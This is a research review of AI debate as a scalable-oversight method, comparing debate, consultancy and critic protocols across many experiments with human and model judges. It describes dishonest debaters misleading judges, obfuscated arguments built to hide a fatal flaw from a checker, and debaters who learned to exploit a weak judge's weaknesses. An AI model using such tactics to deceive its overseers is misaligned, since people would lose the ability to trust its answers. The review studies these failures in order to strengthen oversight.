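Human debaters used the space for their own words instead. Excluding quotes, they together wrote about 960 characters per round, while a consultant wrote about 600. Judges also agreed that consultancies felt much harder to judge, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

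The table rules out the idea that debate works by giving the judge *more* of the story. But a judge needs the right passage, and many quotations don't help if a dishonest consultant chose them all. The figures are therefore compatible with both explanations.

Michael and colleagues ran one question under both debate and consultancy. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the judge had to decide why. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plan, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov's remark that he favours any disturbance close to the United States, and after the first round the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car to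 incriminate them. The judge ended at 99% for the right answer, noting that this evidence came later in the story and that the other debater hadn't contested it.

In the consultancy, a consultant defended the wrong answer with the same arms sale. No opponent was there to mention the invoice, and the judge didn't reach the right answer. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates two ways that debate can help a judge. The honest debater supplied the missing passage, and the judge became more confident in what it meant because the dishonest debater didn't dispute it.

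Khan and colleagues' arguments-only debates separate these jobs better. Each side still had an opponent who knew the story and could object to any false claim. The judge nevertheless did worse than in either version with quotes, which suggests that having an opponent isn't enough to make claims trustworthy. An honest debater can call a claim false, but a judge who can't see the story has only the two debaters' word to go on. Arnesen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since letting the two sides reply to each other added at most two points once the judge had both cases.

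But those experiments may not be a fair test of Michael and colleagues' explanation, which assumes that debaters avoid claims they expect the opponent to refute. Khan and colleagues selected speeches against a placeholder reply instead of a real opponent, so a claim that was easy to refute carried no penalty. Arnesen and colleagues did train their debaters against real opponents, but with a small model that may have been poor at rebuttal. Student debaters who had argued in competitions would have been much more wary of getting caught, and nobody has tested how well judges do when they see only those students' quotes.

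The better-supported explanation for debate's success on hidden passages is that debaters find evidence. Judges' trust in unchallenged claims may also contribute when the debaters are skilled, but no experiment has isolated that effect.

The first step of the two-turn pilot was effectively the quote test with human judges, but Parrish and colleagues published no accuracy figures for it.

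## Judges who see the whole problem but reason less well

When the judge can see the whole problem, debate can help by pointing out what follows from the stated facts or by supplying background knowledge the problem assumes, rather than by finding missing passages. Early experiments of this kind found little or no benefit, while later ones found a clear benefit for some judges and none for others.

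### Trials before the hidden passages

Khan and colleagues turned to hidden passages only after debate had failed on problems that the debaters and judge could both see in full. They had GPT-4 argue for two possible answers to questions from ten tests, including MMLU, a broad collection of school and college exam questions. On nine of the ten tests, the judge, another copy of GPT-4, did worse after a debate than GPT-4 did when it answered directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common misconceptions.

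The team compared debate with the best of four ways of prompting GPT-4 to answer alone, which made the comparison strict. But debate had an advantage, because debaters who were assigned a wrong answer on tests like MMLU often conceded.

GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all these tests, so the team also tried GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, where it scored below 40%. There, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, later said this problem arises whenever a model judges copies of itself, because the transcript mostly adds noise if the model does well alone, and the debaters can't produce valid arguments if it does badly.

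Using a weaker judge should avoid this problem, but reading debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't improve Claude 2's performance on tests like MMLU. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models. The trials took only a few weeks and involved no training, and Valentine doesn't consider them strong evidence against debate.

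When the paper came out, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that its abstract overstated the result. The abstract stated that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, without limiting the claim to one reading test and to debaters who knew more than an otherwise similar judge. Greenblatt thought readers should conclude only that the team had found a case where debate works, not that debate had worked on a task chosen because it was interesting. He suggested physics questions as a more natural test, with a much weaker model as judge and that model's own answers as the baseline.

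Greenblatt suspected that debate failed in these experiments because no model available in early 2024 was a suitable judge. A judge like GPT-3.5 was too weak to follow a debate, while Claude and GPT-4 were so close in ability to the best available debaters that any benefit would be hard to measure. He therefore didn't think the failures showed that debate was a bad idea.

Valentine agreed with much of this, and the published abstract now limits the claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task". Once GPT-5 existed, he wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates about problems that it could see in full but on which GPT-5 did much better. He said he would count it against debate if GPT-4's accuracy didn't improve.

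Nobody seems to have published exactly this test. Carro and colleagues came close in October 2026, with GPT-4o judging debates about science and technology between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o was right 86.4% of the time before the debates and 84.8% afterwards. But GPT-5.2 also scored 84.8% alone, so these questions don't produce the large gap between model generations that Valentine's test requires.

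### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of gap on a much larger scale. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and turned every question into a choice between two answers.

| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
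| GPQA, extractive version | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college exams | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Nothing |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems, each with two short programs as possible solutions | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Deductions from a list of stated rules and facts | Nothing |
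| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the middle two were close in strength. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it was the only judge for MMMU.

Debate beat consultancy with an assigned answer on every type of task, including those where the judge could see everything. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the lead on the image task is statistically significant.) It also beat the unaided judge on the three tasks with a hidden text, except when Gemma 7B was judging. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the comparison with the unaided judge was much less favourable:

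| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

On the image task there was no significant difference either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from debaters no more capable than itself. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the informative cases, and debate helped them little or not at all. This explanation fits Greenblatt's suspicion that a judge can be too weak or too strong for debate to help. But it excludes the two judges for which debate did harm. And because four judges were tested, a single result at p = 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit.

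Kenton and colleagues had the judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, but this made no difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspect that the weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the better reasoning in the debate. If so, a judge that reasons less well than the debaters has to check their arguments with the same limited ability that made it need their help. A judge that lacks only information largely avoids this problem. The team also suspects that ordinary training prepares models much better for answering questions than for judging debates, and that some training in judging would help.

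### The same science questions with and without a hidden text

GPQA appears in two versions, which together come closest to a paired test of the information gap and the reasoning gap. In one version, the debaters and the judge see only the question. In the other, the debaters also have an expert's explanation of the correct answer, and the judge sees only what they quote from it. If debate helped much more in the second version, the difference would suggest how much of its usual success comes from hidden information.

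Kenton and colleagues did not test this difference directly. They show accuracy on individual tasks only in charts, and in their significance tests they pool each version of GPQA with the other tasks of its type.

The two versions also differ in what the debaters know and can quote, as well as in what the judge can see. The explanation tells the debaters which answer is right and why, so it makes them much better at chemistry or physics. It also gives the dishonest debater much less to quote than a QuALITY story would, since the whole text supports the other side. A cleaner comparison would keep the debaters equally well informed in both versions and change only what the judge can see.

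### Errors with the evidence in view

PrOntoQA comes closest to isolating a reasoning gap, because the judge sees every relevant fact. For example, the judge might read that Fae is a cat, along with some rules about cats and other animals, and have to decide whether Fae is herbivorous. The judge chooses between two chains of reasoning, one correct and the other made by reversing statements in the correct one.

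Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater had argued badly. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it.

In Khan and colleagues' hidden-passage debates, by contrast, logical errors were rare and the usual problem was a missing quote. The comparison is rough, because Khan's judges were human and Kenton and colleagues read only 12 transcripts. But it suggests the two designs test different abilities. A better debater would find the missing quote, whereas on PrOntoQA the debater had often already made the decisive point.

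The team also read 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, where the causes were more varied. In six cases, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the wrong answer. Two verdicts came from poor arguments by the honest debater, and two from a judge who overlooked part of the question. One was a logical error, and one involved a question that could not be settled without looking something up.

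### Stronger debaters matter less

Valentine had also wanted someone to check whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate on tasks other than QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues tested this by rating five debaters in one-turn debates, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. On the tasks with a hidden text, the judge was again more accurate when the debaters were rated higher. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Debaters were still more persuasive when they defended the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their overall skill.

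Kenton and colleagues think the judge relies less on the debaters when it can see the problem itself. This makes debate safer in one respect, because a skilled liar has less influence, but it also limits how much a skilled honest debater can help. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports similar debates on TruthfulQA, in which the judge's performance improved with its general capability, but the debaters' performance stayed constant as they became more capable. The researchers expected the debaters' performance to stay constant because a stronger model argues both sides.

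### When the stronger model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and the other has to oppose it. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time on the text tasks with nothing hidden and 71% of the time on the image task.

In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. A developer who used those verdicts as a reward would therefore reinforce the model's mistakes about as strongly as its correct answers. In open debate, the judge followed the model's choice less often. As a result, the judge's accuracy fell slightly when the model was right and rose by much more when it was wrong.

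Whether the trade improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the model chooses correctly with probability *q*. Compared with open consultancy, debate costs the judge *x* points of accuracy when the model is right and gains *y* points when it is wrong. The overall change is

(1 − *q*)*y* − *qx*

which is positive only if *y*/*x* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.84, debate has to gain 5.25 points on the model's mistakes for every point it loses on its correct answers. With *q* at 0.88, as on the tasks with a hidden text, it has to gain 7.3.

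On tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under the two protocols, so its gains must have been roughly at the break-even ratio. Weaker judges were less accurate with open debate than with the other protocol. As models improve and *q* rises, open debate will be less likely to produce the higher average accuracy, even if it is still much better at exposing the remaining mistakes.

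### Checking a single proposed answer

The clearest positive results with nothing hidden from the judge come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026). One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. A weaker judge sees the problem, the single proposed solution and both sides' arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct.

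This differs from debate between assigned answers because neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it considers wrong. The critic may agree with the proposer. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the same proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

There were 976 problems from programming competitions, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid.

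Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. They first calculate a score called F1 for the judge's "correct" labels:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the "correct" labels and one for the "incorrect" labels. For the "correct" labels, a hit is a right solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution that it accepts, and a miss is a right solution that it rejects. For the "incorrect" labels, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects.

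Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.41, the average of its F1 scores of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". A judge that correctly labels 70% of the right solutions and 70% of the wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.67.

The last two columns show how often judges checked claims for themselves when they reached the right verdict, based on a review of their written reasoning.

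| Debater and judge | Problems | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Checked claims, consultancy | Checked claims, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
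| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. The paper treats the smaller figure as the safer estimate.

Where debate helped, it mainly improved how well judges identified wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for "incorrect" labels but by only 4 to 7 for "correct" labels. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution reinforces flawed work. Opus 4.5 was partly an exception. It had been too strict when it saw only the solution, so its most common change of verdict was from rejecting a correct solution to accepting it.

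### When a critic helps

The difference between debater and judge in solving problems doesn't explain these results. It was smallest for the first Qwen pairing, where debate helped, and larger for the second, where it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited greatly. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead:

1. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution.
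2. The judge must treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. It gains nothing from simply summarising what each side said.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this ability alone wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present.

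The first condition follows almost from arithmetic alone, since a critic that classifies solutions no better than the judge can do little to improve the judge's accuracy. The second is more informative about how debate works, but the evidence for it is weaker. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so it can't separate their effects. The judges in the successful pairings also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they would have done about as well by simply copying the critic. Checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead the judge, but nobody instructed these critics to argue for a verdict they considered wrong.

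On the programming problems, using two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap with debate. Double consultancy had done better on hidden passages, where each consultant defended a different answer and brought the judge new quotes. A judge who can already see the whole problem needs someone to examine the answer, which a second advocate may not do.

These results are good evidence that debate can help a judge who reasons less well than the debaters, at least when objections are easy to check. A critic can give an input on which a program fails, or point to a grid that contradicts the proposer's rule. The judge can check that case even if it could not have found the case itself. Flaws in research plans and essays are seldom so easy to confirm, and the paper presents the extension to such work as a hypothesis.

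All these models were prompted to debate without being trained for it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge did raise accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Letting the experts reach agreement

Jiang and colleagues tried to work around the judge's limited reasoning by giving the judge less to decide. In their alternative to debate, called disagreement resolution, two models with different answers looked for the point where they disagreed. Over up to five turns, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then judged the result. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

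The judge saw the question and all the answer options. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are all sets of expert-level questions. The researchers kept the 620 cases in which two expert models initially disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges in the main comparison were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
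|---|---|
| Only the question and all the options | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two experts | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from the two experts | 57.0% |
| The result of disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

On average, the arguments in the debates didn't help these judges identify the right side. The debate score was almost 30 points above the unaided score, but the debate narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right, so tossing a coin would have scored 50%. The unaided judge had to choose among all the options, of which there could be many.

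Accuracy varied widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini scored 64% and 69% after debates on GPQA with the two pairs of experts, but only 35% and 33% on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemma 3 4B averaged about 47% across all conditions. When the researchers balanced the sample so that each expert was right about half the time, accuracy after debate averaged only about 42% across judges and question sets. Part of the shortfall may come from judges choosing an answer that neither expert had defended.

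Disagreement resolution did much better, but the judge contributed very little. GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer in 605 of the 607 cases where the experts agreed at the end, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the experts settled on the right answer. Always choosing the stronger expert's initial answer would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%, although a judge wouldn't know which expert was stronger.

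Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both protocols are vulnerable if the experts are dishonest. Disagreement resolution may therefore be a good way to get more accurate answers from cooperative models, but it offers little protection against two models that agree on a false answer. Debate is meant to provide that protection by giving one of the models a reason to object.

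The judge's ability also affected which method worked better. In tests with one pair of experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups did about 3 points better with debate. A judge apparently needs a certain level of ability to learn much from two opposing arguments.

### People and models on the same debates

Most experiments with nothing hidden from the judge have used models as judges. Carro and colleagues also recruited 507 people to judge debates on ten scientific and technological subjects that the public knows little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant judged one question before and after reading the arguments, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in three turns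 of up to 100 words per debater.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before a debate and 53 afterwards. The improvement is encouraging, but their accuracy after a debate still isn't clearly better than guessing between two answers.

The advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The two groups finished 9 points apart, but the figures imply that the consultancy group had only 80 judges. With samples of 92 and 80, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 24 points. The stronger evidence for debate is that the same people did better after reading a debate than before.

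Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When groups voted after the debate, giving more weight to confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right.

The same debates had mixed effects on models. These figures are for models that answered without instructions to hold any particular belief:

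| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma 3 4B are statistically significant. The larger models had much less room to improve than the people did, which may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why Gemma lost 25 points. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues also found that the smallest judge in each of their experiments gained nothing from debate, and the smallest judge in Jiang and colleagues' experiments did no better than chance. This is fairly consistent evidence that very weak models can't use arguments about problems they can see, although it doesn't show where a person would fall on the same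 scale.

Carro and colleagues' results for people also provide little evidence about reasoning, since most of the participants probably lacked facts that the debaters could supply. The same is true of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Neither experiment had people judge a program, proof or logic puzzle that contained everything they needed. The evidence on reasoning gaps in these studies therefore comes from model judges, and it is most favourable on problems where a critic's objection is easy to check.

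## Arguments too long for the judge to check

A critic can give even a weak judge something to check by naming an input that makes a program fail, but the critic has to find that input first. In an obfuscated argument, the flaw lies somewhere in a long chain of steps, and neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate it. The opposing debater may be certain the conclusion is false and still have no specific error to show the judge.

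### Debates about physics puzzles

The problem came up when Barnes and Christiano set out to test the 2018 proposal with human debaters and judges, as they describe in *Debate update* (2020). Researchers and contractors debated physics questions, which Michael and colleagues describe as simple but counterintuitive and mostly taken from the book *Thinking Physics*. Examples include puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

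The judges were online workers. The early ones were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions on a screening test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could see the whole question, and nobody hid any text from them. They may have lacked some facts about physics, but they mostly lacked skill at it, so this is one of the few experiments that gave human judges something close to a reasoning gap.

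In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they meant by a word halfway through. The team responded with a stricter format:

1. Each debater supports an answer with several smaller questions and answers.
2. Each may object to the other's claims.
3. The debate moves to one disputed claim, which the debaters break down in the same way.
4. Whoever wins the final round, about a claim small enough for the judge to assess, wins the debate.

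The researchers also added cross-examination to stop debaters from changing their meaning. They could save a copy of an AI debater when it made a statement and question that copy later. For human debaters, they brought in a teammate who could read the debate only up to that statement.

These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but dishonest debaters could still build obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to find. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. Their worked examples show that people can construct such arguments about ordinary questions, but the researchers give no figures for how often the arguments fooled a judge. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically.

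### Fifty steps, one of them wrong

Suppose an argument has 50 steps and needs all of them. Exactly one is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Taken alone, each step looks 98% safe. If the steps were independent, the chance that the whole argument was sound would be

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

But here the steps aren't independent, because one of them is always wrong. The honest debater has other reasons to think the conclusion is false, and so knows the argument is unsound, but can only guess which step is wrong and will guess correctly 1 time in 50.

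A judge who checks 10 of the 50 steps at random has a 20% chance of catching the error. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawless or to contain one error, ten clean checks would raise their confidence that it was flawless to only 56% (1/1.8). To have a 90% chance of catching the error, the judge has to check 45 steps, so the debate saves almost no work.

More checking also does harm if the judge makes mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will reject 64% of flawless 50-step arguments if they check every step. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a person questioning a single AI model. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but gives the person another chance to reject a true one. The paper also describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues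 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

Length matters less when an argument doesn't need every step to be right. If it fails only when at least 10 of the 50 steps are wrong, a judge who checks 10 steps at random will find an error in a failed argument about 92% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted with arguments that are either short enough or robust enough for this kind of checking. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

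### Hiding a flaw without knowing where it is

The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the error is either. Say the debater must defend a false claim *F*. The method is to pick some statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, and argue for two things:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Since *F* is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on *A*. The debater then defends each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which produces four claims, still with exactly one false. After six rounds of splitting there are 64 claims, and each has a 98.4% chance of being true.

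In a physics debate, the uncertain statement would be the kind of substantial claim about the problem that an honest debater might also make. It should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.

The prime-counting debate in the 2018 proposal avoided this difficulty because Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which he wouldn't know. RSA-2048 is a very large number used as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it is composite, but no one knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

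Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the judge could see that ruling out every factor is much harder than running a test for primes. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. In one set of examples, the debaters had expanded less than half of each honest argument and already had around 30 claims. Their largest disagreement about the probability of a single claim was between nearly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement the researchers considered unreasonable. A judge who distrusted all long arguments would therefore also reject true answers.

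Honest arguments become this long because experts rarely reason in a form that a layperson can check. A physicist may see the answer at once through a concept that took years to learn, but replacing that concept with elementary steps can take pages. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about AI models, whose own reasoning may be short while the version a human could judge is too long for them to write out.

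Commenters on the physics work proposed two remedies. One was for the honest debater to start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument looked suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's suspicion might come down to a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that an approach will get messy, and a judge can't check such a feeling.

The other proposal was for both debaters to write out their complete arguments first and then quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this works if the arguments are short enough to write down. In terms of the 2018 theory, though, debaters limited to polynomial time could settle only problems in the class MA under this proposal. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may also make random checks, which is far short of the original hope of reaching PSPACE.

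### Why stories seldom cause the problem

Michael and colleagues looked for obfuscated arguments in their hidden-passage debates and did not find them to be a significant problem. They note that the physics debates, unlike theirs, had a recursive structure, no quoted evidence and no questions from the judge. (Barnes and Christiano's notes mention Wikipedia quotes that a debater might have used, so the physics debates may have included some evidence.) The physics team had also chosen a small number of tricky questions to find out where the best possible debate would fail.

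Quotes probably make the largest difference. A lie about a story usually contradicts particular lines in it, and an opponent who has read the story can look for those lines. One verified quote may then refute the claim without the judge having to examine the rest of the argument.

Debaters also had little room in their turns for a long argument. In debates between people, each side wrote about 1,300 characters on average, excluding quotes. A 50-step argument of that length would have 26 characters, or about five words, per step. Khan and colleagues' debaters could each write at most 450 words over three rounds, which would allow nine words per step for the same argument.

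Both teams recorded whether a debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge, the closest category to obfuscation in their lists of errors. This applied to 4% of the wrong verdicts (one debate) in Michael and colleagues' debates and 9% in Khan and colleagues'. But the debaters may not have tried hard enough to confuse anyone. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. They also accept that on some questions the best arguments from both sides might be too complex for the judge, and hope that the judge would then report being unsure.

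Stories more often cause the difficulty that Barnes had pointed out, where the evidence is spread over many weak quotes. Suppose the judge starts at 50% and an honest debater has ten quotes, each of which alone would multiply the odds of the right reading by 1.5. If the quotes are independent, together they should raise the judge to 98% (odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1). If all ten repeat the same hint, the judge should stop at 60%. The verdict therefore depends on how much the quotes overlap, which the judge can't learn from any single quote.

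Similar difficulties were fairly common in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In 26% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. These cases differ from obfuscation, where one hidden flaw in a 50-step chain brings down the whole argument. An honest case built from many weak quotes can hold up even without a few of them. In both situations, though, the judge has to trust an overall conclusion that nobody can demonstrate by pointing to a single step or quote.

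### What extra rounds do

In Khan and colleagues' six-round debates, GPT-3.5-Turbo became a less accurate judge as the debate went on, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. If length alone confused judges, both should have done worse.

The researchers suspect that the wrong side became more persuasive in later rounds, partly because the honest debater kept failing to find the best quotes. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate candidate speeches during the debates, its confidence in the wrong side's answer fell from round to round. So it isn't clear why the extra rounds didn't help.

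*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing rebuttals from debates made no measurable difference. In the standard version, the proposer and critic each made an opening speech and then a rebuttal. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. The critic's opening speech accounted for the whole benefit. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't include.

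The two experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because an extra round adds another speech about the same question without making the conclusion depend on more steps. GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline shows that a weak judge can lose track of a longer exchange, even when the decisive evidence might fit in one line.

Elasky and colleagues write that the worry about obfuscation does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes one argument, one rebuttal and particular limits on computing power. That description seems inaccurate, since debates in the theory can run for many rounds. A better reason is that their tasks let the critic bypass the argument, because the critic can show that a program is wrong by giving a test it fails, without finding the mistake in its author's reasoning.

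### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Where no such shortcut exists, an obfuscated argument can at least force a draw, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The sketch relies on a newer protocol that is supposed to turn the draw into a loss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still lists obfuscation as an unsolved problem for debate.

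The new protocol comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which part is wrong. He only has to give sensible probabilities:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
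3. Bob gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

At the end, Alice's payoff is

*a*(*v* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability, *v* is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not, and *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, *v* comes from a random draw from Bob's probabilities for the subclaims, so Alice also gains if his estimates contradict one another.

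In the 50-step example, Bob can answer that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every step a 98% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance at all. Suppose Alice picks a step at random and says that 98% is too high. On average she gains

(1/50)(0.98) − (49/50)(0.02) = 0

Saying "too low" also gains her nothing on average. She can gain only if she knows something about where the error is, and in that case pursuing the error would expose her own argument.

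Bob can answer easily here because the example is simple. For more complicated arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy that leaves a dishonest Alice with almost no advantage on average and requires only moderately more computing than hers. They construct it by running Alice's strategy against trial probabilities and adjusting those probabilities until she can't tell them from the true ones.

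### What the protocol assumes

To win, an honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim her argument might raise. Her argument must be stable too, because otherwise Bob could defeat a true claim by slightly lowering his probabilities for many of its parts.

An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε* when each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most *ε*. This must hold for every *ε*, however the changes are related. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

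Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would require one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong. If a random quarter of the favourable studies is always wrong, each has *ε* = 1/4 and the conclusion changes every time, so *ρ* is 4. If an argument has 50 steps that must all hold, one wrong step is enough to change the conclusion. Each step can then have *ε* = 1/50 while the conclusion always changes, so *ρ* is 50.

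The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only when *ρ* is much smaller than *q*, the number of subclaims at each split. If every step has to hold, *ρ* equals *q*, so the protocol saves no work on long chains of strict deductions. The computing that Bob needs also grows with 2^(3*q*). With 50 subclaims at once this would be 2^150, so Alice has to split her argument a few claims at a time.

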